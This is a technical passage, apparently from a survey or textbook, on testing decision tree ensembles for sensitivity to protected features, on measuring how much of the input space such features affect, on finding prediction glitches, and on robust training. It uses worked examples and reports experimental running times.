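The unstable boxes show where a particular attacker can succeed. For some purposes, a yes-or-no answer for the whole model is enough. For example, a bank may want to know whether changing any applicant's recorded sex can change the loan decision.

### Sensitivity and the confidence gap

Let $F$ be the set of features being tested and $c(x)$ the sum of the trees' outputs in an additive ensemble at $x$. As before, the model is sensitive to $F$ if two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that agree outside $F$ get different predictions, so a proof of insensitivity must rule out every such pair.

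This definition treats a move from 50.1% to 49.9% the same as a complete reversal, which is more worrying. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues give an example of such a reversal, a loan model that confidently approves a 25-year-old man who spends 55,000 and confidently rejects an otherwise identical applicant who spends 50,000.

To find such cases, Ahmad and colleagues add a gap $p$ between 0 and 0.5. The model must give the positive class a probability of at least $0.5 + p$ at $x$ and at most $0.5 - p$ at $x'$. In terms of the sums, this means

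$$c(x) \ge \delta, \qquad c(x') \le -\delta, \qquad \delta = \ln\frac{0.5+p}{0.5-p}.$$

With $p = 0.15$, one probability must be at least 65% and the other at most 35%, and $\delta$ is about 0.62. Setting $p = 0$ gives the basic definition, except that a single input whose sum is exactly zero then meets both conditions.

Their example is a system that recommends television shows. It has three features with values from 0 to 30, and two trees:

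- $T_1$ tests whether $f_1 < 10$. If so, it outputs 0.1 when $f_2 < 5$ and 1.1 otherwise. If not, it outputs 1.2 when $f_3 < 10$ and 1.1 otherwise.
- $T_2$ tests whether $f_2 < 3$. If so, it outputs $-1.2$ when $f_3 < 15$ and 0.6 otherwise. If not, it outputs 10 when $f_1 < 7$ and $-10$ otherwise.

At $(6, 4, 14)$ the trees output 0.1 and 10, so the sum is 10.1 and the probability is 99.996%. Raising $f_1$ from 6 to 8 changes the second output to $-10$. The sum falls to $-9.9$ and the probability to 0.005%.

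The model is also sensitive to the other two features, but less so. For each feature, the table gives the pair with the largest possible gap.

| Feature | Pair of inputs | Sums | Largest $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $(6, 4, 14)$ and $(8, 4, 14)$ | 10.1 and $-9.9$ | 0.49995 |
| $f_2$ | $(12, 2, 17)$ and $(12, 4, 17)$ | 1.7 and $-8.9$ | 0.35 |
| $f_3$ | $(6, 2, 17)$ and $(6, 2, 14)$ | 0.7 and $-1.1$ | 0.17 |

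With $p = 0.2$, the model is still sensitive to $f_1$ and $f_2$ but not to $f_3$.

Without a gap, testing features one at a time is enough. Suppose two inputs differ in two features and get different predictions. If we change one feature and then the other, the prediction must change at one of these steps, and the inputs before and after that step differ in a single feature. A model is therefore sensitive to a set of features exactly when it is sensitive to at least one of them.

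This shortcut fails when there is a gap. Suppose a model has two yes-or-no features, and its sum starts at $-1$ and rises by 1 for each "yes". Changing both features can move the sum from $-1$ to 1, but changing one moves it by only 1. For $\delta = 1$, the model is therefore sensitive to the two features together but to neither alone.

Many programs store a category such as ethnicity as several yes-or-no columns, exactly one of which is "yes". No two valid records differ in just one of these columns, so a test restricted to valid records has to include all the category's columns in $F$.

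### Features that never change a prediction

A feature that appears in no split can't change any prediction. A bank can guarantee this for an applicant's sex by deleting that column before training, but the guarantee is weak because other columns may carry the same information. For example, the census data that Varshney and colleagues use has a relationship column with values such as "husband". Adding this column to $F$ would let the test detect indirect use of sex through it, but the test would also detect any legitimate use of the column.

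A feature can also appear in splits and still never change a prediction. The additive example with three trees tests $x_1$ in two trees and $x_2$ in one. It has four possible sums:

| | $x_1 < 5$ | $x_1 \ge 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2 < 2$ | $-2.5$ | $-2$ |
| $x_2 \ge 2$ | $0.5$ | $1$ |

Changing $x_1$ never changes the sign of the sum, so the model is not sensitive to $x_1$. Changing $x_2$ across its threshold always changes the sign.

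The feature $x_1$ still affects the probability, which rises from 62% to 73% in the bottom row. If a bank approved only applicants with a probability above 70%, $x_1$ would decide the outcome for everyone with $x_2 \ge 2$. A proof of insensitivity therefore holds only for the cut-off it assumes.

Feature importance scores don't show whether a set of features can change a prediction. One common score counts the splits that use a feature. It ranks $x_1$ above $x_2$ here, although only $x_2$ can change the prediction. A feature with one split deep in one tree gets a low score, but it can still flip the prediction if the other trees' outputs sum to nearly zero.

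### Sensitivity as a stability question

A model is insensitive to $F$ exactly when it is stable at every input against an attacker who can set the features in $F$ to any values but can't change the others. Calzavara and colleagues use this link in their work on discrimination to conclude that a model is insensitive to $F$ if their stability analysis returns no unstable boxes. For an ensemble, the analysis can return boxes even when the model is insensitive, because boxes that the algorithm has left undecided may be false alarms. In a two-class model, a box that the algorithm has marked as unstable does prove sensitivity.

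In the running tree, an attacker with full control of $x_1$ succeeds exactly where $x_2$ is above 5 and at most 8. If both features range from 0 to 20, this region has an area of 60 out of 400, compared with 6 for an attacker who can change $x_1$ by at most 1.

For a feature that can take any value in a range, the size of the permitted change affects the size of the unstable region but not whether it is empty. If changing the feature flips the prediction, we can make the change in small steps, and at least one step must flip it. This argument doesn't work for yes-or-no features. It also doesn't work when there is a confidence gap, because the probability could drift from 90% to 10% without any single step crossing the whole gap.

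### Why ensembles are hard to check

For a single tree, we can test sensitivity to $F$ by comparing every pair of leaves with different classes. The tree is sensitive exactly when the boxes of some pair overlap on every feature outside $F$. In the running tree, one leaf predicts $-1$ for $x_1 \le 10$ and $x_2 > 5$, and another predicts $+1$ for $x_1 > 10$ and $x_2 \le 8$. Their ranges for $x_2$ overlap, so the tree is sensitive to $x_1$. The number of comparisons grows only with the square of the number of leaves.

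For additive ensembles, Ahmad and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, even when $F$ contains a single feature and the trees are three levels deep. Their proof turns the clauses of a 3-SAT problem into trees, much as Kantchelian and colleagues did for evasion, and then adds a clause requiring a new variable to be true. If the new variable is false, the sum is always negative. If it is true, the sum is positive exactly when the other variables satisfy all the original clauses. The ensemble is therefore sensitive to the new variable exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

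Varshney and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard even when every tree has only one split. They use the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the integers in a list add up to a target $k$. Each integer $u_i$ gets a tree that outputs $u_i$ if a yes-or-no feature $f_i$ is "yes" and 0 otherwise. One more tree outputs $-k + 0.5$ if the feature $f'$ is "yes" and $-k - 0.5$ otherwise.

If the chosen integers add up to $s$, changing $f'$ moves the ensemble's sum between $s - k - 0.5$ and $s - k + 0.5$. Since $s$ and $k$ are whole numbers, these two values have opposite signs only if $s = k$. Suppose the integers are 3, 5 and 8. If the target $k$ is 11, choosing 3 and 8 gives the sums $-0.5$ and $0.5$, so the model is sensitive to $f'$. If the target is 10, no choice of integers adds up to it, so the model is insensitive to $f'$.

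With one-split trees, robustness at a known input is easy to check when the attacker's changes form a box. Sensitivity is harder to check because the features outside $F$ must bring the sum close enough to zero for $F$ to change its sign. Subset-sum is hard because it also requires hitting a narrow target.

Varshney and colleagues also prove that one-split ensembles become easy to check if the number of features outside $F$ is bounded. We can find the lowest and highest total that the trees testing $F$ can contribute, then try every combination of intervals for the few remaining features.

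Subset-sum is also hard only when the integers are large. Dynamic programming solves it by keeping a list of the totals reachable so far, which is fast if there are few distinct totals. Ensembles of one-split trees whose leaf values have two decimal places should therefore be feasible to check. This reasoning doesn't apply to deeper trees, where the effect of one feature depends on the others.

### Searching for two inputs at once

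A solver can look for a counterexample pair directly if the encoding contains two copies of the input. As in the mixed-integer program for a single input, each copy has ordered threshold variables that select one leaf of each tree. Two further constraints define a counterexample pair:

- **Equality outside $F$.** The two copies have the same threshold variables for every feature outside $F$.
- **Output gap.** The selected leaves add up to at least $\delta$ in one copy and at most $-\delta$ in the other.

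The television model has two thresholds per feature, so each copy needs six threshold variables. To test $f_1$, the copies share the four variables for $f_2$ and $f_3$, so there are eight distinct variables in total. One solution puts $f_1$ below 7 in the first copy and between 7 and 10 in the second, with $f_2$ between 3 and 5 and $f_3$ between 10 and 15 in both. It describes infinitely many pairs of inputs, including $(6, 4, 14)$ and $(8, 4, 14)$.

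Ahmad and colleagues' tool, SensPB, encodes all this as pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities between weighted sums of yes-or-no variables. They chose this form because adding up leaf values resembles the knapsack problem of choosing items with fixed weights. With a general SMT encoding, the solver may not be able to use this structure.

### What rounding does to the answers

Pseudo-Boolean solvers need whole-number weights, but leaf values are decimals. SensPB multiplies the leaf values by a precision factor $\alpha$, then rounds them up in the copy whose sum must be high and down in the copy whose sum must be low. It also loosens the two limits. Every true counterexample pair therefore still satisfies the constraints, so if the solver finds no solution, the model is provably insensitive at that gap.

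However, a reported pair may be false. In the three-tree example, take $F = \{x_1\}$, $p = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$. The output $-0.5$ is rounded to $-1$ in the low copy. The rounded sum for $(4, 3)$ is then $1 - 1 + 0 = 0$, so the solver can choose $(4, 3)$ as the low input and $(6, 3)$ as the high input. But the true sums are 0.5 and 1, so both predictions are positive. With $\alpha = 2$, every scaled leaf value is a whole number, and the solver correctly finds no pair.

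Ahmad and colleagues bound this error. For $m$ trees, the sums at a reported pair satisfy

$$c(x) \ge \delta - \frac{m+1}{\alpha}, \qquad c(x') \le -\delta + \frac{m+1}{\alpha}.$$

The main experiments used $\alpha = 10m$ and $p = 0.15$. With these values, the error is about 0.1 for a large ensemble and $\delta$ is about 0.62, so every reported pair still flips the prediction, even if its gap is slightly smaller than requested. Running the model on a pair shows whether it reaches the requested gap.

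Higher precision also seems to add little running time. On an ensemble trained on the IJCNN dataset, the running time stayed between about 16 and 22 seconds as $\alpha$ rose from 100 to 1,000,000. A large $\alpha$ is therefore a sensible default.

Mixed-integer programs use the decimal leaf values directly, but solvers such as Gurobi calculate with limited precision and accept small violations of the constraints. Any pair they report can be checked by running the model on both inputs. A report that no pair exists is harder to check, because numerical errors can make the solver miss a real one. SensPB's deliberate rounding is therefore an advantage when the result has to serve as a proof of insensitivity.

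### A faster mixed-integer program

Varshney and colleagues first duplicated the mixed-integer encoding of Kantchelian and colleagues, but this basic version was slower than SensPB. Their tool SViM adds three things to it:

- **Unaffected leaves.** If no test on the path to a leaf uses a feature in $F$, the two inputs either both reach the leaf or both miss it. The leaf's variable must therefore be the same in both copies.
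- **A shorter sum.** Subtracting the two output conditions shows that the outputs must differ by at least $2\delta$. Unaffected leaves cancel out, so only the others remain in this inequality.
- **An objective.** The solver maximises the difference between the two outputs, which directs the search towards a flip.

Suppose we test $f_3$ in the television model with $p = 0.25$, which requires a difference of about 2.2. The leaves with values 10 and $-10$ cancel out because their paths never test $f_3$. Changing $f_3$ can alter $T_1$'s output by at most 0.1 and $T_2$'s by at most 1.8. The total of 1.9 is less than 2.2, so the shorter sum rules out every pair at once.

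The constraints on unaffected leaves and the shorter sum follow from the original encoding, so they don't remove any solutions. They only save the solver from deriving these facts itself. Varshney and colleagues switched the constraints off one at a time and found that the shorter sum produced most of the speedup. Adding the constraints on unaffected leaves as well made little difference.

### Running times

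Ahmad and colleagues tested one feature at a time, with a limit of one hour per feature. They compared SensPB with their own version of an SMT encoding and with Veritas. The table gives average times for some of the models.

| Dataset | Trees | Depth | SensPB | SMT | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 5 | 2.8 s | 2.8 s | 2.5 s |
| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 5.8 s | 57 s | 198 s |
| Cod-RNA | 80 | 4 | 8.3 s | 106 s | 346 s |
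| MNIST, two digits | 50 | 6 | 15 s | Time limit | Time limit |
| IJCNN | 60 | 8 | 331 s | Time limit | Out of memory |
| HIGGS | 100 | 8 | 1,188 s | Time limit | Time limit |

SensPB also timed out on at least one feature in each of the IJCNN and HIGGS models. The number of trees alone was again a poor predictor of difficulty. On randomly generated data with 10 features, SensPB took 5.6 seconds on average for 100 trees of depth 6 and 16.5 seconds for 200.

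The comparison with Veritas is indirect, because Veritas doesn't test sensitivity. Ahmad and colleagues used it to maximise the difference between the outputs at two inputs that differ in one feature. A large difference doesn't guarantee a flip, since the two sums could be 6 and 1, which give the same prediction. With an hour per feature, Veritas did at least as well as SensPB on 89% of the features for the Diabetes model in the table but 37.5% for Cod-RNA.

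The gap can affect running time much more than the precision does. On the IJCNN model, SensPB took about 16 seconds at $p = 0.1$ and 17 seconds at $p = 0.2$, but 1,100 seconds at $p = 0.4$. Pairs with a small gap are probably common and so quick to find, whereas finding pairs with a large gap requires searching much more of the space.

In the 2026 experiments, Varshney and colleagues ran SViM on 1,290 single-feature tests of two-class models, also with a one-hour limit. On the 1,103 tests that took at least a second, SViM was about 5 times as fast as SensPB on average and 8 times as fast as the basic mixed-integer program. SViM finished every test, while SensPB timed out on 205 and the basic program on 153.

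The tests used gaps of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which can't be distances from a probability of 0.5. In an earlier talk, Varshney (2025) defined the gap as a distance from zero in the model's output. If the tests used the same definition, the gaps correspond to probabilities of at least 62%, 73% and 82% for the positive class.

Varshney and colleagues tested SViM on two-class models with 800 trees and a maximum depth of 5 or 6, and on two-class models of depth 8 with 60 trees. Their description of SViM as scaling to "800 trees of depth 8" combines the limits of these different models. An ensemble with 800 trees of depth 8 would have up to four times as many leaves as one with 800 trees of depth 6, and the experiments don't show how long SViM would take on it.

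SViM also handles models with more than two classes, which SensPB can't do. Given two classes, it looks for a pair of inputs, one in each class. On 538 such tests, it was about 15 times as fast as the basic program. SViM again finished every test, while the basic program timed out on 256. For the image models, the tests covered only the 100 pixels that the trees used most. Proving that a feature never matters in a ten-class model would require ruling out all 45 pairs of classes.

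SViM became faster when it could vary up to five features at once. One possible reason is that pairs become easier to find, since every pair for a small set of features is also a pair for any larger set that contains it. Varshney and colleagues instead attribute the speedup to a smaller search space, since fewer features have to stay equal. That explanation is less likely, because each feature added to $F$ gives the solver more variables to choose, as the copies no longer share them.

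### Conditions under which a feature doesn't matter

In most trained models, at least some features can change a prediction. In the experiments with SensPB, the Cod-RNA model was sensitive to all its features, and the two Diabetes models were sensitive to 44% and 80% of theirs. None of the ten pixels tested on the MNIST model could flip its prediction with the required gap. Calzavara and colleagues mention an earlier SMT-based fairness test that only two of 40 models passed, and consider such an unconditional requirement too strict in practice.

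A model fails the test if even one unusual pair exists, even if the feature never matters for most people. Naik and colleagues therefore count how many regions such pairs affect, while Varshney and colleagues look for pairs that resemble real data. Calzavara and colleagues' fairness verifier describes groups of people for whom the feature provably makes no difference.

The verifier takes the unstable boxes for an attacker who controls the protected features, then searches for short conditions as it did for the running tree. If the search finishes, the conditions cover every input outside the boxes, because any such input lies beyond at least one edge of each box, and the inequalities for those edges together form a valid condition.

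To make the conditions easier to read, the search never combines values that can't occur together when a category is split across several yes-or-no columns. It also merges conditions that differ only in the category's value into statements such as "credit history is good or merely delayed".

Calzavara and colleagues applied the verifier to scikit-learn forests with sex as the protected feature. The table gives results for the largest models in their main experiments, each with 13 trees of maximum depth 6. The last two columns give the share of inputs inside the unstable boxes, which is an upper limit on the share whose prediction could change if sex were changed.

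| Dataset | Accuracy | Flagged test records | Flagged random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 0.840 | 0.6% | 23.5% |
| German credit | 0.730 | 37.5% | 48.6% |
| Health | 0.810 | 2.0% | 25.9% |

The random inputs spread over much more of the input space than the test records do, so a model can show almost no discrimination on familiar cases and still depend on sex in much of the remaining space. Similarly, ten conditions covered most of the Adult test records, but even the best twenty covered only about 30% of the random inputs.

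When limited to six rounds, so that no condition had more than six inequalities, the search took about 30 minutes for Adult, five minutes for German credit and 13 seconds for Health. After six rounds, the German credit conditions still failed to cover 41.5% of the test records, although the unstable boxes contained only 37.5%. A seventh round eliminated this difference. The running time grew exponentially with the number of rounds, the number of trees and their depth.

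The German credit data describe 1,000 people who applied for a loan, and the model predicts whether each is a high or low risk. Changing the recorded sex provably never alters the prediction for either of these groups:

- People with no checking account and no other instalment plans, whose savings the bank has on record.
- People with no checking account who ask for between 250 and 7,464.50 marks and don't have a critical credit history.

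Calzavara and colleagues suggest that, for the first group, the savings record is enough for the model to decide without using sex. This is plausible, but the proof shows only that sex makes no difference for that group, not which feature the model uses instead.

The verifier works on forests that vote, and Ahmad and colleagues could not get it to work with XGBoost models. For an additive ensemble, the two-copy encoding can still check a condition that someone proposes, but it doesn't discover conditions. For example, to test whether sex matters above a certain salary, we add that salary limit to both copies and have the solver search for two inputs that differ only in sex but get different predictions. If it finds none, sex never changes the prediction in that group.

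The additive tools can also handle a two-class voting forest with an odd number of trees. Replacing each leaf's class with $+1$ or $-1$ makes the majority vote equal to the sign of the sum. These values are whole numbers, so SensPB does not need to round them.

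## Measuring how much of the input space is affected

A sensitivity test stops once it finds one counterexample pair, and that pair may describe a person who could not exist. Varshney and colleagues tested whether sex could change the prediction of a model trained on census data. A basic search returned an 86-year-old who works 99 hours a week without pay and has both large capital gains and large capital losses. This example proves that the model is sensitive to sex, but it is weak evidence that sex changes the prediction for any real person.

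The answer is also the same whether a feature matters in one tiny box or in thousands of large ones, so a model still counts as sensitive after a developer removes 90% of the affected boxes.

### Searching for realistic pairs

To find more realistic pairs, Varshney and colleagues let $\pi_f(v)$ be the share of records in a dataset whose value of feature $f$ lies in the same interval between the model's thresholds as $v$. They score a pair of inputs by multiplying these frequencies:

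$$u(x,x') = \prod_f \pi_f(x_f)\,\pi_f(x'_f).$$

The solver then searches for the counterexample pair with the highest score. It maximises $\log u$, which turns the product into a sum and keeps the objective linear.

Multiplying the frequencies assumes that the features are independent. Suppose half of a bank's applicants are under 30 with a low income, and the other half are older with a high income. Each age group and each income group has a frequency of 0.5, so every combination scores $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, even applicants under 30 with a high income, who never appear in the data. Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that the score works less well when features depend strongly on one another.

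Their other method excludes boxes that contain no data. In the bank example, "under 30 with a high income" is such a box. An SMT solver finds empty boxes one at a time, starting with those that restrict a single feature, and the search for counterexample pairs then avoids them. In the experiments, the search used at most 1,500 boxes, each restricting at most three features. Some such limit is necessary because, with many features, almost any small box that restricts all of them is empty.

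To compare the methods, Varshney and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance from the region where each counterexample lies to the nearest data record, using only the features outside the tested set.

| Search | Mean distance to data | Closer than the basic search |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.57 | – |
| Excluding empty boxes | 0.306 | 80.5% of cases |
| Maximising frequencies | 0.26 | 76.6% |
| Both | 0.17 | 86.7% |

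In a diabetes model, for example, the basic search for a pair that differs in blood pressure returned an 81-year-old with 17 pregnancies. The data-aware search returned a 21-year-old whose prediction changes when blood pressure rises from 70 to 79. The distance to the data fell from 0.35 to 0.03.

The data-aware search can still return odd results. With sex as the tested feature in the census model, it returned a 46-year-old who works 50 hours a week, and the distance fell from 0.99 to 0.11. But both records in the pair list the person as a husband, so one of them describes a female husband. The distance doesn't reflect this problem because it is calculated without the tested feature.

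Excluding boxes also weakens a negative result, because a search that finds no pair then proves the model insensitive only outside those boxes. Maximising frequencies doesn't have this drawback, provided that intervals without data get a small positive frequency, which they need because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

### Counting affected regions

Naik and colleagues count the regions in which a feature matters. Each region has its own string of bits $b$, with one bit per threshold. Let $V(b)$ be the ensemble's sum in that region. For a set of features $F$, the region is affected if there is another string $b'$ such that:

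- $b$ and $b'$ agree on every bit that belongs to a feature outside $F$.
- They differ in at most $d$ bits, so the change crosses at most $d$ thresholds.
- $|V(b) - V(b')| > G$ for a chosen gap $G$.

The last condition depends on how much the sum changes, so a region can count as affected even if the predicted class stays the same.

The television model has three features, each with two thresholds and so three intervals. This makes $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ regions, few enough to count by hand. The output of $T_1$ always lies between 0.1 and 1.2. When $f_2 \ge 3$, $T_2$ outputs $10$ if $f_1 < 7$ and $-10$ otherwise. When $f_2 < 3$, $T_2$ outputs only $-1.2$ or $0.6$.

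Take $d = 1$ and $G = 2$. When $f_2 \ge 3$, moving $f_1$ across 7 changes the sum by 20. The affected regions combine the two lower intervals of $f_1$ with the two upper intervals of $f_2$ and any interval of $f_3$, which gives $2 \times 2 \times 3 = 12$ regions. Moving $f_1$ across its other threshold, 10, changes only $T_1$, and the change is too small to count.

Moving $f_2$ across 3 always changes the sum by at least 8.8, so it affects $2 \times 3 \times 3 = 18$ regions. Changing $f_3$ never changes the sum by more than 1.8, so it affects none. The largest change comes from $f_1$, but $f_2$ affects more regions.

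### Computing the count for larger models

Listing every region is impossible for a large ensemble, so Naik and colleagues represent trees as algebraic decision diagrams. Such a diagram tests one bit at a time, like a tree, but stores identical parts only once and ends in numbers. Adding or subtracting two diagrams gives a diagram of the result. In principle, one can add the diagrams of all the trees, subtract a copy in which the tested features may differ, and count the bit strings for which the difference exceeds $G$, but the combined diagram soon becomes too large for memory.

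Their tool, XCount, first splits the problem into one case for each pair of intervals of the tested feature that are at most $d$ thresholds apart. In each case, it fixes the feature to one interval in one copy of the trees and to the other interval in the second copy. Many tests then have known outcomes, so XCount can prune the trees. It subtracts one pruned version of each tree from the other and then adds up the differences, so any tree that gives the same output in both versions cancels out.

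For $f_1$ in the television model, we compare the intervals below 7 and from 7 to 10. $T_1$ cancels out because both intervals lie below its threshold of 10. The difference for $T_2$ is 20 if $f_2 \ge 3$ and 0 otherwise. Six of the nine combinations of $f_2$ and $f_3$ satisfy this condition, and each corresponds to two regions, one per interval of $f_1$, which again gives 12 regions.

Adding the counts for different pairs of intervals can count a region twice. With $G = 0.5$, moving $f_2$ across 3 affects 18 regions, and moving it across 5 affects 12. Six regions are in both groups, so the correct total is 24, not 30.

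XCount avoids double counting by keeping a random sample of the affected regions. For each new pair of intervals, it does the following:

1. It removes from the sample every region that the new pair also covers.
2. It adds a fresh random sample of the new pair's affected regions, drawn at the current sampling rate $p$.
3. If the sample would grow too large, it halves $p$ and drops each sampled region with probability one half.

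A region can therefore enter the final sample only through the last pair that covers it. The estimate $\hat C$ is the size of the final sample divided by $p$. Naik and colleagues prove that it satisfies

$$\Pr\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,C \le \hat C \le (1+\varepsilon)\,C\big] \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $C$ is the true count, and the user chooses the error $\varepsilon$ and the failure probability $\delta$. With both set to 0.1, as in the experiments, the limit on the sample size is about 6,600 regions, even if the true count is in the billions.

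### Speed and a test of regularisation

Naik and colleagues compared XCount with a single large decision diagram and with Ganak and ApproxMC, two general programs that count the solutions of a logical formula. They ran 3,194 tests, each with one model and one feature. The models came from ten datasets and had 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. Each test had a limit of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory.

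| Method | Type of count | Tests finished |
|---|---|---|
| XCount | Approximate | 1,552 |
| Ganak | Exact | 721 |
| ApproxMC | Approximate | 579 |
| Single decision diagram | Exact | 153 |

XCount finished fewer than half of the tests, but more than twice as many as any other method. Its completion rate fell below 50% for models with more than 400 thresholds, and the largest model had 4,597. Where Ganak provided an exact count, 99% of XCount's estimates were within 10% of it.

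Naik and colleagues then used the counts to examine L1 regularisation, a training penalty on the size of the leaf values that also discourages unnecessary splits. They trained census models with four penalty strengths and counted the affected regions for 13 features. To make the counts comparable, they divided the input space using the combined thresholds of all four models. Stronger penalties led to fewer affected regions. Accuracy hardly changed, staying between 0.857 and 0.859 for the models with 40 trees.

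They take this as evidence that the count is a useful measure of overfitting. But the gap was fixed at 0.5 and the penalty shrinks the leaf values, so some regions may have dropped out of the count because the model's outputs became smaller, even if the same changes still flip the prediction. Counting only regions where the predicted class changes would separate these effects.

### Measuring the affected volume

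Zhao and colleagues measure a share of volume instead. Their fairness measure has two settings, a tolerance $\epsilon$ for small changes in the non-sensitive features and a minimum confidence $\kappa$. Let $X_\kappa$ be the set of inputs that the model classifies with confidence above $\kappa$. Let $X_{\text{unfair}}$ be the part of $X_\kappa$ where the predicted class can change if the sensitive features take other values and each remaining feature moves by at most its tolerance. The measure is

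$$M = 1 - \frac{|X_{\text{unfair}}|}{|X_\kappa|},$$

where the bars stand for volume. The confidence limit matters when the tolerance is positive, because otherwise inputs right next to a decision boundary would nearly always count as failures.

In the running example's tree, on the square from 0 to 20, changing $x_1$ can flip the prediction in 60 of the 400 units. With $x_1$ as the sensitive feature, no tolerance and no confidence limit, $M$ is therefore 0.85.

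Their tool, BoxQTE, uses an SMT solver to find two boxes with different predictions that contain a counterexample pair. It calculates which part of one box the change can affect, excludes what it has already covered, and searches again. In the running tree, it would find the two leaves whose ranges for $x_2$ overlap between 5 and 8, so 30 units of each leaf's box are affected.

BoxQTE also gives bounds before it finishes. Suppose it runs without a confidence limit and has fully checked boxes that make up 90% of the space, finding that 2% of the whole space is affected. The unchecked 10% could be entirely fair or entirely unfair, so $M$ is between 0.88 and 0.98. BoxQTE handles the largest boxes first to narrow this range quickly.

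Zhao and colleagues tested boosted models with 50 trees of depth 3 on five datasets. BoxQTE found the exact value in all 25 settings within ten minutes, taking 131 seconds on average. They also tested a method adapted from work on neural networks, which repeatedly splits any region that contains a counterexample. Its three versions finished only 5, 9 and 6 settings. The computation BoxQTE needs grows steeply with model size, because the number of boxes typically grows exponentially and it compares them in pairs.

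With no tolerance or confidence limit, $M$ was 0.918 for age in a bank-marketing model, so changing age could alter the prediction in about 8% of the space. In a German credit model, $M$ for age was 0.9996, which leaves about 0.04% of the space. BoxQTE still drew 999,987 discriminatory inputs from that 0.04% in a total of 32 seconds, while the best of four testing tools found 1,930 in an hour.

### Glitches

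A large affected region can be harmless if it only reflects a sensible cut-off. If a university admits everyone with a grade above 8.6, some applicants with nearly equal grades must get different decisions. Rejecting applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepting one with 8.65 is more suspicious. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) calls such a reversal a glitch.

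A glitch consists of three inputs $x^-$, $x$ and $x^+$ that differ only in feature $i$, with $x^-_i < x_i < x^+_i$. The output $h$ must either fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. The magnitude of the glitch is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer inputs:

$$\frac{\min\{|h(x)-h(x^-)|,\ |h(x)-h(x^+)|\}}{x^+_i - x^-_i}.$$

In a breast-cancer model, raising a measure of dents in the cell outlines from 0.0507 to 0.0526 lowered the predicted probability of cancer from 0.80 to 0.29. Raising it further to 0.0539 increased the probability to 0.71. The magnitude is the smaller of the two jumps, 0.42, divided by the full change in the feature, 0.0032, which is about 130 on the feature's original scale.

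Three oncologists independently confirmed that this behaviour was an anomaly. However, the example input is unrealistic, because one of the other features, the standard error of the cell radius, is $-0.6$, and a standard error can't be negative. A realistic value may well lie in the same interval and give the same output, but the example alone doesn't show this.

Chandra and colleagues search for glitches with a mixed-integer program that contains three copies of the input, one more than a sensitivity test needs. They prove that the problem is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4. Their tool, Vikriti, found glitches in at least one feature of each of the 15 models tested, which had between 4 and 1,000 trees. Its search for the largest glitch finished within 5,000 seconds on ten of the models.

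Chandra and colleagues also compared glitches with ordinary robustness failures around 2,200 test inputs for a model trained on the IJCNN dataset. An existing verifier found 258 failures. In 35 of these, nearby training records had different labels, so a change of prediction was expected. Vikriti found 34 glitches around the same kind of sample. Glitches are therefore a more selective warning sign, although some also match real reversals in the training data. The team suspects that most glitches arise where training data are scarce, but hasn't tested this.

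A glitch with a large magnitude may occupy only a thin slice of the input space. In a tree ensemble, the outer inputs of a glitch must lie on opposite sides of at least two thresholds, so the largest magnitudes tend to occur where two thresholds are very close together.

### Count, volume and probability

The television model shows how far a count and a volume can differ. In the table, an affected region has the same definition as before, with $d = 1$ and $G = 2$, and each feature ranges from 0 to 30.

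| Feature | Share of regions | Share of volume |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 44% | 30% |
| $f_2$ | 67% | 17% |
| $f_3$ | 0% | 0% |

The order of $f_1$ and $f_2$ is reversed. Changes in $f_2$ matter only when $f_2$ is below 5, which covers two of its three intervals but only a sixth of its range. The probability under the data can differ from both of these fractions. If 95% of viewers have $f_1 \ge 10$ and $f_2 \ge 5$, neither feature affects more than 5% of viewers.

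The measures also depend on different choices. Adding a threshold at $f_2 = 20$ that changes no output would raise the share of regions for $f_1$ from 44% to 50% without changing its share of the volume. Extending the range of $f_1$ from 30 to 300 would cut its share of the volume from 30% to 3% but leave its share of regions unchanged. A probability depends on neither choice, but estimating it requires data that represent future inputs.

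The probability is the natural measure of discrimination among ordinary applicants, because it estimates how many people are affected. Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space, and that XCount could check this. But XCount counts regions, and 1% of the regions could contain most of the bank's applicants. A count is better suited to comparing versions of a model on a shared set of thresholds.

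A low probability gives little protection against an attacker who can deliberately choose an input from a rare region. A small volume doesn't help much either. In the German credit model, the region affected by age is about 0.04% of the space, so an attacker submitting random inputs would find it after about 2,500 attempts on average, and one with a copy of the model could find it with a solver.

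Against this attacker, the yes-or-no question is the right one, as long as the search covers only inputs the attacker can produce. The limits on the search should come from what is possible, such as a rule that byte and packet counts must match. Excluding every box that contains no data would remove the unusual inputs an attacker has most reason to try. If the attacker has to start from an existing record, as an applicant with a fixed age and credit history does, the distribution of those records matters again, and the robustness or resilience score is more informative than a yes-or-no answer.

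## Retraining, constraining or rejecting inputs when a model fails

When a model is easy to evade, its owner can train a new one to resist attacks, or restrict the new model to make it easier to verify. The owner can also keep the old model and reject inputs where its predictions are unstable. These options have very different drawbacks.

### Training against the worst case

An ordinary tree-learning algorithm builds a tree from the root down. At each node it tries every feature and threshold, finds the best prediction for each side, and keeps the split with the smallest total error on the training data. It computes this error assuming that no training point moves.

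Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *Treant*, score each split by its loss under attack instead:

$$\mathcal{L}^A(t,D)=\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \max_{z\in A(x)} \ell(t(z),y),$$

where $y$ is the correct value for $x$ and $\ell$ measures the error of one prediction. A candidate split divides the training points into those that always go left, those that always go right, and those the attacker can send either way. Each point that can go either way counts with the larger of its two possible errors.

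One example has seven training points with correct values $-2, -1, 0, 2, 2, 2, 2$. A split on feature $p$ sends the first three points left. The ordinary algorithm predicts $-1$ on the left and $2$ on the right, for a total squared error of 2. But the attacker can push the third point across the threshold, which raises its error from 1 to 4 and the total to 5. TREANT accounts for this move and predicts $-1.5$ on the left and $1.6$ on the right, so the attacker can't raise the total above 3.7.

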